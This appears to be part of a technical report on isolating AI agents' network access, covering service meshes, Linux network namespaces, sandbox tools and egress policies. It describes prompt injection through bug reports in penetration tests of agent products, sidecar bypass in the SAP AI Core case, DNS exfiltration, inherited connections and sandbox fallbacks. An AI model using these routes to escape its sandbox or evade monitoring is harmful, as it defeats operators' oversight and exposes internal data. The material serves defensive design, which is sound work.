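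The researchers gained some form of access to the host in 10 of the 12 systems. Those 10 include the three systems without a sandbox and others that failed because of shared folders or excessive privileges, so the figure doesn't measure how often flat networks cause escapes. The network was central in the two cases just described, and three of the nine containerised systems used host network mode. Some penetration testing tools have a reason to use this mode because they scan networks at a low level and need privileges that containers normally lack. An ordinary coding agent should need those privileges less often. Pasquini and colleagues work for Cracken, which sells a competing product, but they name the exact version of each system they tested, so others can check the findings.

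The guardrails did not compensate for the open networks. Seven of the systems restricted the commands or targets that an agent could choose, and RedAmon had a list of about 150 forbidden domains. All of these checks applied to what the model proposed to do, not to the connections the worker made, so code already running in the worker could bypass them.

Pasquini and colleagues recommend putting the orchestrator on a separate network and opening only the ports that it and the worker need. They consider this separation mandatory if the orchestrator runs directly on the host. They also recommend requiring a login for the orchestrator's interface, but only as an extra safeguard, because the worker should not be able to reach the interface at all.

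### If outsiders cannot connect, are internal services safe?

Many unprotected internal services, such as databases, have run for years without trouble because they have no public address, the firewall blocks incoming connections, and only the company's own software can use them. Blocking outsiders removes by far the largest group of potential attackers, and people the company trusts wrote or chose most of the software inside.

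An agent runs scripts from an internal address, possibly before any colleague has read them. The scripts can do damage if the agent overreaches, and a successful prompt injection lets an outsider use an internal machine without having to cross the firewall.

*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research team's 2025 tests of two proprietary agent products. The team wanted to see whether formal security reviews and stricter coding standards had made these products safer than open-source ones. In both products, the team ran its own commands in the agent's container and found the container poorly isolated.

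The first product was an assistant that diagnoses and fixes bugs reported on GitHub. The researchers had its source code and a diagram of its infrastructure, and worked on a copy outside the production system. Someone without permission to change a project's code could plant instructions in a bug report, and these took effect when the project's owner asked the assistant to look at the report. From the container, the researchers could use internal resources, including cloud storage with copies of other projects that used the assistant. They also opened a connection from the container to a server outside the company and used it to control the container. A firewall that blocks only incoming connections does not prevent this, because the connection starts inside.

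The second product let users build chatbots that could run Python code. Its containers ran on Kubernetes with no outbound restrictions and held settings that named internal services. Data from one session could also persist into another, so one user might see another's files.

Two products are too few to estimate how common such weaknesses are. Eykholt and colleagues also do not say whether the first container could use the storage because of its place in the network or because of a credential it held, and they do not report using any internal service from the second container. The tests do show that a container can lack isolation even when other parts of the product were developed carefully.

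Eykholt and colleagues interviewed the developers. One team had relied on its existing cloud infrastructure, which had hosted ordinary applications and included monitoring for unusual behaviour. The monitoring did not flag the malicious activity because it came from trusted internal services rather than outside addresses. The researchers call agents "controllable insiders" and recommend limiting their outbound connections to expressly authorised destinations.

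Attackers can also take control of ordinary software, and defenders worried about flat networks long before agents existed. But a coding agent routinely runs newly written code, whereas a web server runs a stranger's code only when something has gone wrong.

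## How can a service mesh take an agent beyond its own credential?

Many organisations add a service mesh to an open cluster network like the one described above. The mesh encrypts traffic between services and attaches an identity to every program's calls, so each service can check which program is calling. An agent inside the mesh gets an identity too, and through it can receive access that nobody meant to give it.

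### Proxies, routes and certificates

A large application may consist of dozens of small services that call one another over the network. Without a mesh, the developers of each service have to write or import code to encrypt traffic and check callers. A mesh moves that work into proxies. In the older design, every pod gets its own proxy, called a sidecar, which runs next to the application. Istio, a widely used open-source mesh for Kubernetes, sets up rules inside the pod that redirect the application's connections through the sidecar, so the application needs no changes.

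A central control program configures the proxies. It keeps a registry of the cluster's services and by default sends every proxy the routes to all of them. A script in any pod can therefore call a registered service by name, and the proxy will have a route for the request.

The proxies protect these calls with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol that secures websites. A website proves its identity with a certificate, a signed statement that links a name to a cryptographic key. The visitor's browser usually presents no certificate, but in mutual TLS both ends do. Using a certificate requires the matching private key, so a program cannot impersonate another just by taking over its IP address.

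The name in the certificate is the workload identity, meaning the identity that infrastructure attaches to a running program. On Kubernetes, Istio takes it from the pod's service account, an account for software rather than people. According to Istio's *Security*, a helper program beside the sidecar proxy creates a private key and sends a signing request, along with the pod's credentials, to the control program, which checks the credentials and signs the certificate. The helper renews the certificate periodically. Linkerd, another mesh for Kubernetes, works in much the same way. According to Linkerd's *Automatic mTLS*, each certificate belongs to the service account of the proxy's pod and expires after 24 hours.

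### One request, from an agent to customer records

Suppose a company has a reporting application that runs under a service account called "reports". It looks up customer names in an internal service, "customer-records", whose mesh policy admits only callers with the "reports" identity. A developer wants an agent to correct sales reports. The developer copies the application's settings file, replaces the program with an agent sandbox, and gives the agent a read-only token for the sales database. The copy still names the "reports" account. A script that the agent writes could then get customer data as follows.

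1. The script sends an ordinary, unencrypted web request to "customer-records", with no password or token.
2. The rules inside the pod redirect the request to the sidecar. They apply to the pod's traffic in general, whichever program sent it.
3. The sidecar connects to the proxy beside customer-records, and the two exchange certificates. The sidecar checks that the other certificate belongs to an account authorised to run that service. Its own certificate names "reports".
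4. The receiving proxy verifies the certificate, finds the rule that admits "reports", and passes the request on.
5. Customer-records, which leaves the checking of callers to the mesh, returns the data.

The agent's call did not use its database token. The earlier procedure for calculating effective access counts the "reports" identity as a credential for every call from the sandbox, and adds customer-records to the services the agent can reach on the first pass. The receiving proxy's log would also show "reports" as the caller, making it hard for an investigator to tell the agent's requests from the application's.

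The mesh correctly identified the service account that the call came from. The mistake was to run two programs with different purposes under one account. The same thing happens if the developer puts the agent's container in the application's own pod, because a pod has only one service account. It can also happen without any copying, because Kubernetes assigns a default account to every pod whose settings do not name one. An agent may therefore share its identity with unrelated programs in the same namespace.

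### Without a policy, the mesh admits everyone

In the example, customer-records had an authorisation policy. If no such policy applies to a service, Istio allows all requests to it. Istio's *Security Best Practices* warns that mutual TLS provides authentication only, so anyone with a valid certificate can use the service. By default, Istio's proxies also accept unencrypted calls that carry no certificate. This "permissive" mode lets a company add services to the mesh one at a time, but a caller may not need a mesh identity.

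Linkerd's *Authorization Policy* lists six settings for incoming traffic, and the default, "all-unauthenticated", similarly allows everything. A new installation of either mesh therefore leaves the agent with about the same reach as a flat network. Encryption protects the traffic from eavesdroppers but does not restrict who may call a service. Developers may remove a service's own login because they assume the mesh now checks callers, which leaves the service with less protection than it had before the mesh.

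An intermediate setting in Linkerd admits any client with a mesh identity. This keeps out pods outside the mesh, but an agent whose pod has joined still passes the check. To exclude the agent, the policy must list the service accounts that may call.

### Calls to hosts the mesh does not know

A mesh also handles calls to destinations missing from its registry, such as public websites or a database on an older machine outside the cluster. Under Istio's default setting, ALLOW_ANY, the proxy passes these calls through, according to *Accessing External Services*. The page describes this as a convenient way to start but says stricter control is usually preferable. *Deploy egress gateways for Istio service mesh add-on for Azure Kubernetes Service* describes the same default in Microsoft's managed version.

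The alternative, REGISTRY_ONLY, blocks traffic to unregistered hosts. It still allows traffic to registered services, including the cluster's internal databases and admin interfaces. In Linkerd, an operator controls outbound traffic by creating a resource described in Linkerd's *EgressNetwork*. The operator must set the resource to either allow or deny traffic that no specific rule covers. Unless the operator lists particular addresses, the resource applies to all destinations outside the cluster and none inside it. These settings mainly address data leaks, while access to internal services depends on the policies at the services themselves.

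### A sidecar cannot confine the program beside it

Even the stricter settings only affect traffic that goes through the proxy. Istio describes REGISTRY_ONLY as best-effort and calls it "a common misconception" that the setting works as a security policy preventing all access to undeclared services. Linkerd warns that no service mesh can provide "a strong security guarantee about egress traffic by itself", because a malicious program could bypass the sidecar proxy.

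The weakness arises because the sidecar shares the pod's network namespace with the application, including the loopback interface, where Istio's proxy offers debugging functions. Istio says there is "no trust boundary" between the sidecar and the application, and that the application may be able to alter or replace the sidecar or remove the rules that redirect traffic to it. Those rules also cover only TCP, so other traffic, such as UDP, which carries most DNS lookups, does not pass through the sidecar.

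Istio's *Security Model* advises operators to assume that an attacker who controls an application also controls its sidecar and can copy the workload's private key. Another program could then use the key to impersonate the workload. An agent's operator should plan for this because the sandbox routinely runs new code.

Istio does guarantee that a caller cannot bypass another pod's sidecar. In the customer-records example, code in the agent's pod might evade that pod's proxy, but the proxy in front of customer-records would still check the request. Operators can therefore rely more on rules applied where a request arrives than on rules applied where it leaves. Istio's authorisation policies are of the more dependable kind, since they currently cover only incoming traffic.

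### SAP AI Core in 2024

Wiz's *SAPwned* shows what can happen when a sidecar is the main barrier. The researchers signed up as ordinary customers of SAP AI Core, a cloud service for training and running AI models, and ran their own code in a pod, as the service intended. An Istio sidecar blocked that code from contacting the internal network. The researchers got around the sidecar's traffic rules and found several internal services that gave them data or control without requiring a credential.

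| Internal service | What it gave a caller without a credential |
|---|---|
| Loki, which stores logs | Its configuration, including AWS keys that opened an archive of logs from SAP's services and customers' pods |
| Six shared file systems | Customers' code and training data, which callers could view or edit |
| Tiller, which installs software on the cluster | Passwords for SAP's internal stores of container images and software packages, and the ability to install software with full control of the cluster |

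Access to Tiller was the most damaging. An attacker could have used its passwords to tamper with software that SAP's own services used. The researchers used its ability to install software to gain administrator rights over the cluster, then retrieved the cloud credentials that their own customer account had stored there. They could have read other customers' credentials in the same way.

Wiz reported the findings on 25 January 2024. SAP fixed the first flaw and replaced the exposed secrets on 16 February, but on 28 February Wiz reported two more flaws that defeated the fix. SAP deployed fixes for everything on 15 May, according to both Wiz and SecurityWeek, and Wiz published its findings in July. Wiz says the research did not compromise any customer data.

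The researchers wrote the code themselves, so the case isn't evidence of whether an AI agent would look for such services. It is still relevant to agents' network access, because an agent's sandbox also runs arbitrary code by design. Wiz argues that if the internal services had required authentication, the same bypass would have been a minor incident instead of a complete takeover. A barrier outside the pod might also have stopped it, since the code could not have altered that barrier by changing its pod's settings.

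### One proxy for each machine

Istio's newer design, ambient mode, moves the proxy out of the pod. One shared proxy, ztunnel, runs on each machine and handles the traffic of every mesh pod there. Ztunnel can request certificates only for service accounts with pods on its own machine. The application has no access to the private keys, so a hostile script cannot copy them and use them elsewhere.

The change does not solve the problem in the customer-records example. Ztunnel identifies a call by the pod it came from, so every call from an agent's pod running as "reports" still gets the "reports" identity.

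| | Sidecar | Node-level proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Where the proxy runs | In the agent's pod | In a separate pod on the same machine |
| Identity on the agent's calls | The pod's service account | The pod's service account |
| Can code in the agent's pod copy the private key? | Istio advises assuming that it can | Not without also breaking into the proxy |
| Does Istio guarantee that outgoing traffic uses the proxy? | No | No |
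| What an attacker gains by taking over the proxy | One pod's identity | The identities of all mesh workloads on the machine |

Ztunnel handles connections but does not inspect the web requests inside them. It can therefore block the agent from connecting to customer-records, but it cannot let the agent read a record while preventing it from deleting one. For that, the operator has to add a waypoint proxy, which inspects the requests themselves.

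### A separate identity and policies that deny by default

The simplest remedy for a shared identity is to give each agent its own. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes that every agent on Kubernetes run under its own service account, never the default one. Each agent then also needs its own pod, since containers in a pod share a service account. The paper presents a design and reports no measurements of how well it resists attacks, but the recommendation to use separate accounts follows directly from how a mesh assigns identities.

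Podala Narasimha also recommends leaving the Kubernetes token out of sandboxes that run code. A pod's token lets programs in the pod call the Kubernetes API, so removing it closes one route to further access. The pod keeps its mesh identity, however, because it still has a service account and the proxy obtains a certificate for that account by other means.

A new identity restricts the agent only if services treat it differently from the old one. If customer-records has no authorization policy, it will accept requests from "report-agent" just as it does from "reports". Istio therefore recommends default deny, for the same reason that Saltzer and Schroeder do.

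Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux, sets such a default with a policy that allows nothing. Once an allow policy applies to a service, Istio refuses any request that no allow policy matches, and operators can open individual connections by adding more of them. Canonical's *Hardened mode* explains that a global rule denying everything would rule out such exceptions, because Istio checks deny rules before allow rules. In the example, one added rule would admit "reports" to customer-records. The agent's requests would arrive as "report-agent", match no rule and fail. Waypoint proxies need their own version of the default, which Istio has supported since version 1.25.

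These policies have several gaps that matter for an agent:

- They protect only services that have a mesh proxy in front of them. A database outside the mesh never consults them.
- Rules that name identities depend on mutual TLS. Google Cloud's *Authorization policy overview* requires the strict mode, which rejects unencrypted calls, for any rule based on the caller's identity.
- A proxy and the application behind it may read the same web path differently, so a rule that forbids one path can miss another spelling of it. Istio recommends listing the permitted paths instead.
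- In some protocols, the server sends data as soon as a client connects. Those first bytes reach the caller before the policy check.

As in the chains of agents described earlier, a separate identity shows which software is acting but not which user set the task. Podala Narasimha suggests exchanging the user's token for a narrower one that identifies both the user and the agent. The receiving service then allows only actions that both are permitted to take. Services that rely on the mesh alone would need changes to check such a token.

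### Egress gateways and a policy beneath the mesh

Istio and Linkerd both say that operators need more than the sidecar for outbound traffic. One common addition is an egress gateway, a proxy at the edge of the mesh that all outgoing calls are supposed to pass through. It runs apart from the agent's pod, under its own service account, so code in the sandbox cannot modify it. Operators can log and restrict all outside connections there.

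Installing a gateway does not force traffic to use it. Istio's *Egress Gateways* states that Istio cannot securely enforce gateway use, because a program that bypasses its sidecar can connect directly to the outside host. Traffic can also bypass the gateway without any attacker if the operator configures only some of it to go through. In Istio's first worked example, the operator routes unencrypted web traffic to a news site through the gateway, while encrypted traffic to the same site still leaves directly.

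In a second Istio example, a pod with no sidecar successfully fetches a page from the news site over an encrypted connection, even though a gateway exists. The operator then adds a Kubernetes network policy, which filters packets beneath the mesh and lets the pod contact only the name server, the mesh's control program and the gateway. The same request now times out. It succeeds again after the operator gives the pod a sidecar that routes traffic through the gateway. The network policy makes the gateway the only way out, even if the program bypasses its proxy.

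In an account Istio published in 2026, an operations team combined all these measures. The team had moved services from AWS to its own machines, where the network was flat, and changing the firewall would have meant waiting for other departments. It used Istio's ambient mode, blocked all incoming requests by default and opened connections by service identity. Outbound traffic went through gateways, and network policies underneath let only those gateways reach the internet. The team concluded that it needed both the mesh and the network policies because each catches things the other cannot. The account reports a security review but no attempt to break the system, so it is better evidence that operators can build such a system than of how well it withstands attack.

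In ambient mode, calls between services travel through encrypted tunnels to a single port, 15008, so a packet filter has to match on that port instead of the one the database or web service uses. If the operator opens port 15008 from the sandbox to every pod, the agent can contact every service in the mesh, and only the authorisation policies determine which ones respond. A tighter rule opens the port only to the pods the agent's task requires.

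## How does a network namespace cut a sandbox off?

A mesh sidecar is a weak barrier because it shares a Linux network namespace with the program beside it. A namespace can stop a script from connecting to anything if the agent's code runs alone inside it and the controls sit outside. Claude Code and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, both build their Linux sandboxes this way.

### A new namespace has no path out

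Processes on a Linux machine normally share one set of network resources, but a network namespace gives a group of them a separate set. According to the Linux manual page *network_namespaces(7)*, each namespace has its own network interfaces, routing table, firewall rules and port numbers. Any program that a process starts belongs to the same namespace, unless something with enough privilege moves it.

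A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, and kevinboone.me's *Container from scratch* notes that even this starts switched off. The routing table is empty too. If the sales-report script tried to connect to the database at 10.20.4.7 from there, it would fail because there is no route, before any firewall checked the connection. In practice the script would fail earlier, because it could not contact a DNS server to look up "sales-db.internal".

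The host's loopback services are also out of reach. Each namespace has its own loopback interface at 127.0.0.1. If the host runs a Redis cache on its loopback interface, a script in the new namespace that connects to 127.0.0.1 can reach only programs in that namespace. Docker's host network mode removes this protection.

### Adding a cable, a route and a filter

To let the script use one database, an administrator can connect the namespace to the host with a virtual cable, which Linux calls a veth pair. It consists of two network interfaces, and whatever enters one comes out of the other. The administrator would run these commands as root on the host:

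```
# 1. Create an empty namespace
ip netns add agent

# 2. Create a cable, move one end inside, give both ends an address
ip link add veth-host type veth peer name veth-agent
ip link set veth-agent netns agent
ip addr add 10.200.0.1/30 dev veth-host
ip -n agent addr add 10.200.0.2/30 dev veth-agent
ip link set veth-host up
ip -n agent link set veth-agent up

# 3. Add a route to the database and let the host forward traffic
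ip -n agent route add 10.20.4.7 via 10.200.0.1
sysctl -w net.ipv4.ip_forward=1

# 4. On the host, permit the database port and drop all other
#    traffic that arrives through the cable
nft add table inet agent
nft add chain inet agent fwd '{ type filter hook forward priority 0; }'
nft add rule inet agent fwd iifname veth-host ip daddr 10.20.4.7 tcp dport 5432 accept
nft add rule inet agent fwd iifname veth-host drop
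nft add chain inet agent inp '{ type filter hook input priority 0; }'
nft add rule inet agent inp iifname veth-host drop
```

After step 1, the namespace is cut off. Step 2 lets the script reach the host's end of the cable, and with it any host service that listens on all addresses. Step 3 lets the script reach the database machine too, but on every port, including any that serves an admin page. Step 4 closes both gaps. Its first chain of rules limits forwarded traffic to port 5432 on the database machine, and its second blocks all traffic addressed to the host itself. On a real system, the administrator should install the filter before connecting the cable, so that the script never has wider access.

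The database's replies also have to get back to 10.200.0.2, but the rest of the network has no route to that address. The host usually solves this by replacing the script's address with its own. The connection then appears to come from the host, so a database that trusts the host's address also trusts the agent.

Docker sets up similar cables for its containers but plugs the host's ends into a shared bridge.

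### An empty namespace with a socket to a proxy

The other common design replaces the cable with a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine that usually appears as a file. A program connects to it by giving the file's path, so it needs no IP address or route and can connect from inside an empty network namespace. A request then travels as follows.

1. The sandbox's launcher creates a Unix socket that leads to a proxy on the host, and makes the socket's file visible inside the sandbox.
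2. Inside the namespace, a small relay program listens on the private loopback interface and copies data to and from the socket.
3. The launcher sets environment variables such as HTTP_PROXY, which tell programs to send their web requests to the relay.
4. The proxy receives each request and checks the destination against its rules. It then opens a connection or refuses.

Most programs expect to find a proxy at a network address. According to the code of Koda, another sandboxing tool, a relay is necessary on Linux because a program in a new namespace cannot reach a proxy on the host's loopback interface. On macOS, by contrast, a single rule can permit the proxy's port and block everything else. A script on Linux can ignore the proxy environment variables, but the namespace gives it no other route to the network.

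A cable works with any program, while the socket helps only programs that use the proxy. UDP traffic and ping cannot leave the sandbox through the socket. Anthropic notes that most database drivers and plain ssh ignore the proxy variables, so they cannot connect even to a permitted host. The sales-report script would probably fail for this reason. Anthropic suggests running such a command outside the sandbox, where it has no network limits. If the command needs only one known database, a cable with a narrow filter or a second socket that leads only to that database would expose much less.

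The socket design is also closer to Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults, because a forgotten proxy setting leaves the script with no connection, while a forgotten filter rule on a cable can leave a path open. The proxy can still become another confused deputy if its rules are too loose, because it runs on the host and can reach whatever the host can, including loopback services.

### What a network namespace does not cover

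Unix sockets can also undermine the isolation. A network namespace separates abstract sockets, which have a name but no file. It does not separate sockets that appear as files, so a process can still use them if it can access the files, as bjencks (2013) pointed out in *Namespaces in operation, part 4*. bjencks suggested hiding the files with a mount namespace, which gives processes their own view of the file system.

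The Docker Engine's control socket is especially dangerous because it gives the same control over containers as the interface in the Docker Desktop flaw described earlier. Anthropic warns that letting a sandbox use it effectively grants access to the host system. Windows Subsystem for Linux (WSL2), which runs Linux programs on Windows, has a less obvious version of the problem because it launches Windows programs by sending a request over a Unix socket. Unless the sandbox blocks that socket, a confined Linux command could start a Windows program outside the namespace.

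A sandboxed script can also reach the network through a connection that another process has already opened. A network socket belongs to the namespace in which it was created, even if another process later inherits it. If a launcher logs in to the database and starts the script without closing that connection, the script can send queries over it from an otherwise empty namespace. The script does not need a password because the database has already checked the launcher's. Launchers should close every connection the script does not need before starting it. A program outside the namespace can also pass an open connection to the script through a Unix socket.

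A single kernel keeps all the namespaces on a machine apart. Anthropic warns that a kernel vulnerability could let code escape from a container, after which the namespace would no longer restrict it.

### Privileges, and why enforcement belongs outside

Linux divides an administrator's powers into units called capabilities, which are different from the references that Hardy recommended. CAP_NET_ADMIN lets a process change the interfaces, routes and firewall rules in its namespace, so a script with this capability could delete a filter there. CAP_NET_RAW lets a process compose packets itself instead of leaving that to the kernel. A script could use it to forge the source address of its packets and, on a shared bridge, might also impersonate a neighbouring container. Some raw packets also bypass the namespace's own firewall.

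In the example above, the filter is on the host, so neither capability would let the script remove it. The rules also identify traffic by the cable it arrives through, which a forged source address does not change. It is still safer to withhold both capabilities, partly because they expose more of the kernel's code to the script. The administrator could start the script like this:

```
ip netns exec agent setpriv --reuid 1001 --regid 1001 \
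  --clear-groups --no-new-privs python3 report.py
```

The script then runs as an ordinary user, and the last option prevents it from gaining privileges by launching a more powerful program.

Creating a network namespace also requires privilege, which developers may not have on their own machines. Bubblewrap, an open-source sandboxing program, avoids this requirement with a user namespace, in which an ordinary user has an administrator's powers over newly created namespaces but not over the host's. Some systems restrict user namespaces. OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that Ubuntu 24.04 may need an extra security profile before bubblewrap can work.

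In the socket design, the proxy has to be outside the namespace for the same reason. The relay inside only copies data, so a script that stops it loses its route out, and a script that replaces it still needs the proxy to allow each request. Developers still try to protect the relay. OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox* records an April 2026 change to Codex's relay processes. Another program running as the same user could potentially have read or altered their memory, so OpenAI blocked the system calls that allow this and made the processes harder to inspect.

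### Containers, micro virtual machines and separate network stacks

Operators who worry about the shared kernel can further isolate the agent's code from it. gVisor intercepts a program's system calls (its requests to the kernel) and handles most of them itself in an ordinary process. A micro virtual machine, or microVM, simulates few devices so that it starts quickly. It runs its own kernel, so a flaw in that kernel does not directly compromise the host. Anthropic cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the quality of the software that runs them and simulates their devices.

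In *Sandlock*, Wang and Zheng (2026) compare several of these designs with their own tool, which can restrict connections without a namespace. The starting times are approximate.

| Design | Kernel | How it can cut off the network | Starting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Shared with the host | Empty network namespace | 30 ms |
| Docker container | Shared with the host | Network namespace | 300 ms |
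| gVisor | Its own layer above the host's kernel | Network namespace | 200 ms |
| Firecracker microVM | Separate | No network card, or one that the host filters | 100 ms |
| Sandlock | Shared with the host | Checks on each connection | 6 ms |

A stronger barrier around the code does not by itself restrict network access. On a flat network, a microVM with a virtual network card can connect to the same databases as a container. Anthropic describes a Firecracker setup that avoids this by giving the machine no external network interface. All traffic goes through vsock, a direct channel between a virtual machine and its host, to a proxy that applies the rules. This is the same as the socket design, except that the agent has a separate kernel.

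The AI company Reflection kept network controls separate from sandbox isolation when it trained its Beam model on tasks in sandboxes across more than 20 clusters. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection first ran all the tasks in gVisor, then moved those with compatibility problems, including some that used several containers, to microVMs. The same network controls worked with both.

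Each Beam sandbox has a component that processes its packets using gVisor's network stack, which turns packets into connections and runs as an ordinary program outside the kernel. If the policy permits a connection, the component opens a new one for the sandbox instead of forwarding the original packets. Because the component works on packets, it should also handle programs that ignore proxy settings, which the socket design cannot do. Permitted connections continue through tunnels, labelled with the sandbox's identity, to a shared service that logs each sandbox's requests. Reflection wanted to protect outside systems from the agents' behaviour and request volume, and to limit reward hacking, in which a model in training scores well without properly doing the task.

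### Sandlock and its measured overhead

Sandlock is for developers who want to confine many short commands without administrator rights or container images. It enforces fixed rules through Landlock, a Linux feature that lets ordinary programs restrict themselves. Landlock's network rules can filter by TCP port but not by destination machine, so a rule that permits port 5432 would allow connections to every PostgreSQL database the host can reach on that port.

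For rules that name a machine, Sandlock uses seccomp, a kernel feature that filters system calls. When the script tries to connect, the kernel pauses it and notifies a supervisor process outside the sandbox. The supervisor copies the destination address, checks the copy and uses it to make the connection. If it approved the original request instead, another part of the script could change the address after the check. Sandlock also looks up each permitted name once, at the start, so a later DNS change cannot point that name at an internal machine.

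Wang and Zheng measured the overhead on one workstation. Sandlock added about 5 milliseconds to the start of a trivial command, and Docker took roughly 44 times as long as Sandlock overall. Redis handled 75,200 write requests per second under Sandlock and 75,500 without it, a difference within the normal variation between runs. Under Docker, Redis reached about 76% of its unconfined speed.

The Redis test used only Sandlock's default fixed rules, which are too coarse to single out one database. When the supervisor had to handle each message, the median round trip rose from 20 to 55 microseconds, with both ends of the connection in a sandbox. That delay is negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a model's reply, but a script that sent 100,000 small queries one after another would take about 3.5 seconds longer. Docker added no measurable delay in this test, because the kernel carries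 traffic on an established connection without going through a supervisor.

Sandlock enforced its policy correctly in ten checks of permitted and forbidden actions. These were simple tests rather than attempts to break out, and Wang and Zheng themselves recommend microVMs where hostile customers share a machine. Sandlock does not run on Linux versions older than 6.12.

### How Claude Code and Codex isolate the network

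On Linux, Claude Code runs sandboxed shell commands in a network namespace with no connection to the user's network and directs their traffic to a proxy outside the namespace. The list of permitted domains starts empty, and in an ordinary session Claude Code asks the user about each new one. The sandbox is off by default. If a required program such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless it is configured to stop instead. Claude may also retry a failed command outside the sandbox, and the permission mode determines who must approve this. An administrator who relies on the sandbox as a security boundary should disable both fallbacks.

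According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex's commands have no network access by default. A user who turns it on gets unrestricted direct access unless they also turn on a separate proxy feature. With both on, Codex uses an empty namespace and a relay to the proxy, and is designed to refuse to run if it cannot find a valid proxy. Once the relay is running, a seccomp filter stops the user's command from creating new Unix sockets, which also keeps it from reaching the Docker control socket. In the cloud version, a setup phase can use the network to install software. Codex then removes any secrets configured for setup before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default.

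| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Sandbox off | Sandbox on, no network access |
| macOS | Apple's Seatbelt sandbox blocks connections except to the proxy | Seatbelt enforces the chosen policy |
| Windows without WSL2 | No sandbox | A separate sandbox, whose stronger mode can use firewall rules |
| New Unix sockets on Linux | Blocked if the user installs an optional filter | Blocked once the relay to the proxy is running |
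| Permitted name that leads to a private address | Proxy connects | Proxy refuses unless the user allows local access |

Claude Code has a setting that lets sandboxed commands use local ports. On a Mac, it gives those commands access to every service on the machine's loopback interface, including any that require no login. On Linux, it has no effect because each command has its own loopback interface.

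For internal systems, the most important difference between the two proxies is how they treat private addresses. Claude Code's proxy refuses to connect to a permitted name that resolves only to loopback, the cloud metadata address or another of the machine's own addresses. Before version 2.1.284, it connected to whatever address the name resolved to. It still connects to other private addresses, so permitting every name under a company's internal domain could give the agent access to many of the company's databases and admin pages. By default, Codex's proxy blocks those connections even when the name is on the allowlist, and OpenAI's *Permissions* describes this as a defence against accidental access to local services.

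## How is an egress policy written and enforced?

A default-deny policy requires a control that can identify the permitted connections. A filter that checks only IP addresses can allow connections to a database at a fixed address, but it cannot distinguish between two websites that share an address. The table shows what five common controls can check when an agent uploads code to a GitHub repository.

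| Control | What it can check | What it cannot distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Packet filter | The destination's address and port | GitHub from other sites at that address |
| Kubernetes NetworkPolicy | Address and port, or labels if the destination is a pod | GitHub from other sites at that address |
| Name-based policy | Whether DNS gave that address for github.com | GitHub from other sites at that address |
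| Forward proxy | The name github.com and the port | An upload from a download |
| Decrypting proxy | The method, path and content of the request | A useful upload from a harmful one, unless the content gives it away |

Many designs combine two of these. A packet filter closes every route but one, and a proxy on the remaining route makes the finer decisions.

### Packet filters

A packet filter, like the one on the virtual cable in the namespace example, applies to every program, including those that ignore proxy settings. simedw describes how the company V7 uses one to force its agents' traffic through a proxy. Each run gets its own bridge, and the filter permits traffic only to the proxy's address and port, logging and dropping everything else. A separate rule stops the sandbox from reaching other services on the host through the bridge's gateway address.

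The rules have to cover every protocol. Firewall rules for IPv4, the older form of internet addressing, do not apply to IPv6 traffic, so a program in a sandbox with both could use IPv6 to get around a strict IPv4 policy. V7 turns IPv6 off on the bridge. It also drops UDP and ICMP, the protocol behind ping, because a program can hide data in either.

Address rules work well for an internal database with a fixed address, but less well for public services, which often change or share addresses. If an operator opens port 443 at a model provider's address, the agent can use every model and operation there, with a key from any account.

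### Kubernetes NetworkPolicy

A NetworkPolicy selects pods by label and lists the connections they may make or accept. It can identify other pods by label too, which helps because pods change addresses when they restart. It identifies anything outside the cluster by address range and cannot refer to host names. It also cannot log the connections it blocks.

Once an egress policy selects a pod, Kubernetes allows that pod only the outbound connections that at least one policy permits. Rules cannot deny connections, so a broad policy still permits everything it covers, however many narrower policies also apply to the pod. The "except" clause, which leaves some addresses out of a permitted range, affects only its own rule, so another policy can still permit those addresses.

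For two pods to connect, the receiving pod's policy must also allow the connection. The owner of a database pod can therefore block connections from sandboxes even if the sandboxes' own policies are too permissive.

Small slips in the file can change its meaning:

- If a policy has no egress rules and its author forgets to list "Egress" under `policyTypes`, it restricts incoming connections and leaves outgoing ones open.
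- A rule can permit pods with a certain label in a certain namespace. One extra hyphen turns this into two separate permissions, one for every pod in that namespace and one for every pod with that label in the sandbox's own namespace.

The network plugin takes a while to apply a new policy, and a pod that starts in the meantime may run unprotected. Kubernetes offers no way to see when the plugin has finished. Pods created after that are isolated from the moment they start, so an operator should install the policy well before creating the first sandbox. If a policy changes while a connection is open, whether that connection stays open depends on the plugin.

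A network policy has no effect unless the cluster's network plugin enforces it. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, clusters on its platform used Flannel by default up to Kubernetes 1.29, and Flannel does not support network policies. From version 1.30, new clusters use Cilium, which does. Even with a suitable plugin, a policy that denies everything is guaranteed to block only TCP, UDP and SCTP traffic, so some plugins may still let pings through.

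### Policies that name hosts

Cilium adds rules based on host names, and its *Layer 7 Policies* explains how they work. Suppose a pod has to download a package from pypi.org, the main public registry for Python.

1. The pod asks the cluster's DNS server for the address of pypi.org.
2. A DNS proxy on the pod's machine intercepts the question and checks the name against a list of permitted lookups. If the name is missing, the proxy answers "refused".
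3. If the name is on the list, the proxy passes the question on and records the addresses in the reply.
4. If a separate rule permits connections to pypi.org, Cilium opens those addresses to the pod until the DNS record expires.
5. The pod connects, and Cilium checks the address and port.

The lists of permitted DNS lookups and permitted connections are independent, and operators often restrict only the connections. Podala Narasimha's example policy for agents on Kubernetes allows outside connections only to a single model endpoint but lets the agent look up any name. A script could then leak data by putting it into the names it looks up, such as subdomains of an attacker's domain, because the DNS server would forward each query to the attacker's server. According to Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies*, a name-based policy on Google's clusters does not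 restrict lookups, so the operator needs another control for them.

The final check still uses an IP address, and many sites share addresses. Google Cloud warns that a rule permitting compute.googleapis.com also allows access to Google Cloud's other APIs, since they all use the same address range. Podala Narasimha's version for Google's clusters permits one Google model endpoint, so it would probably allow access to many other Google services too. The paper also recommends a Google feature that limits where data can go even when a program has valid credentials.

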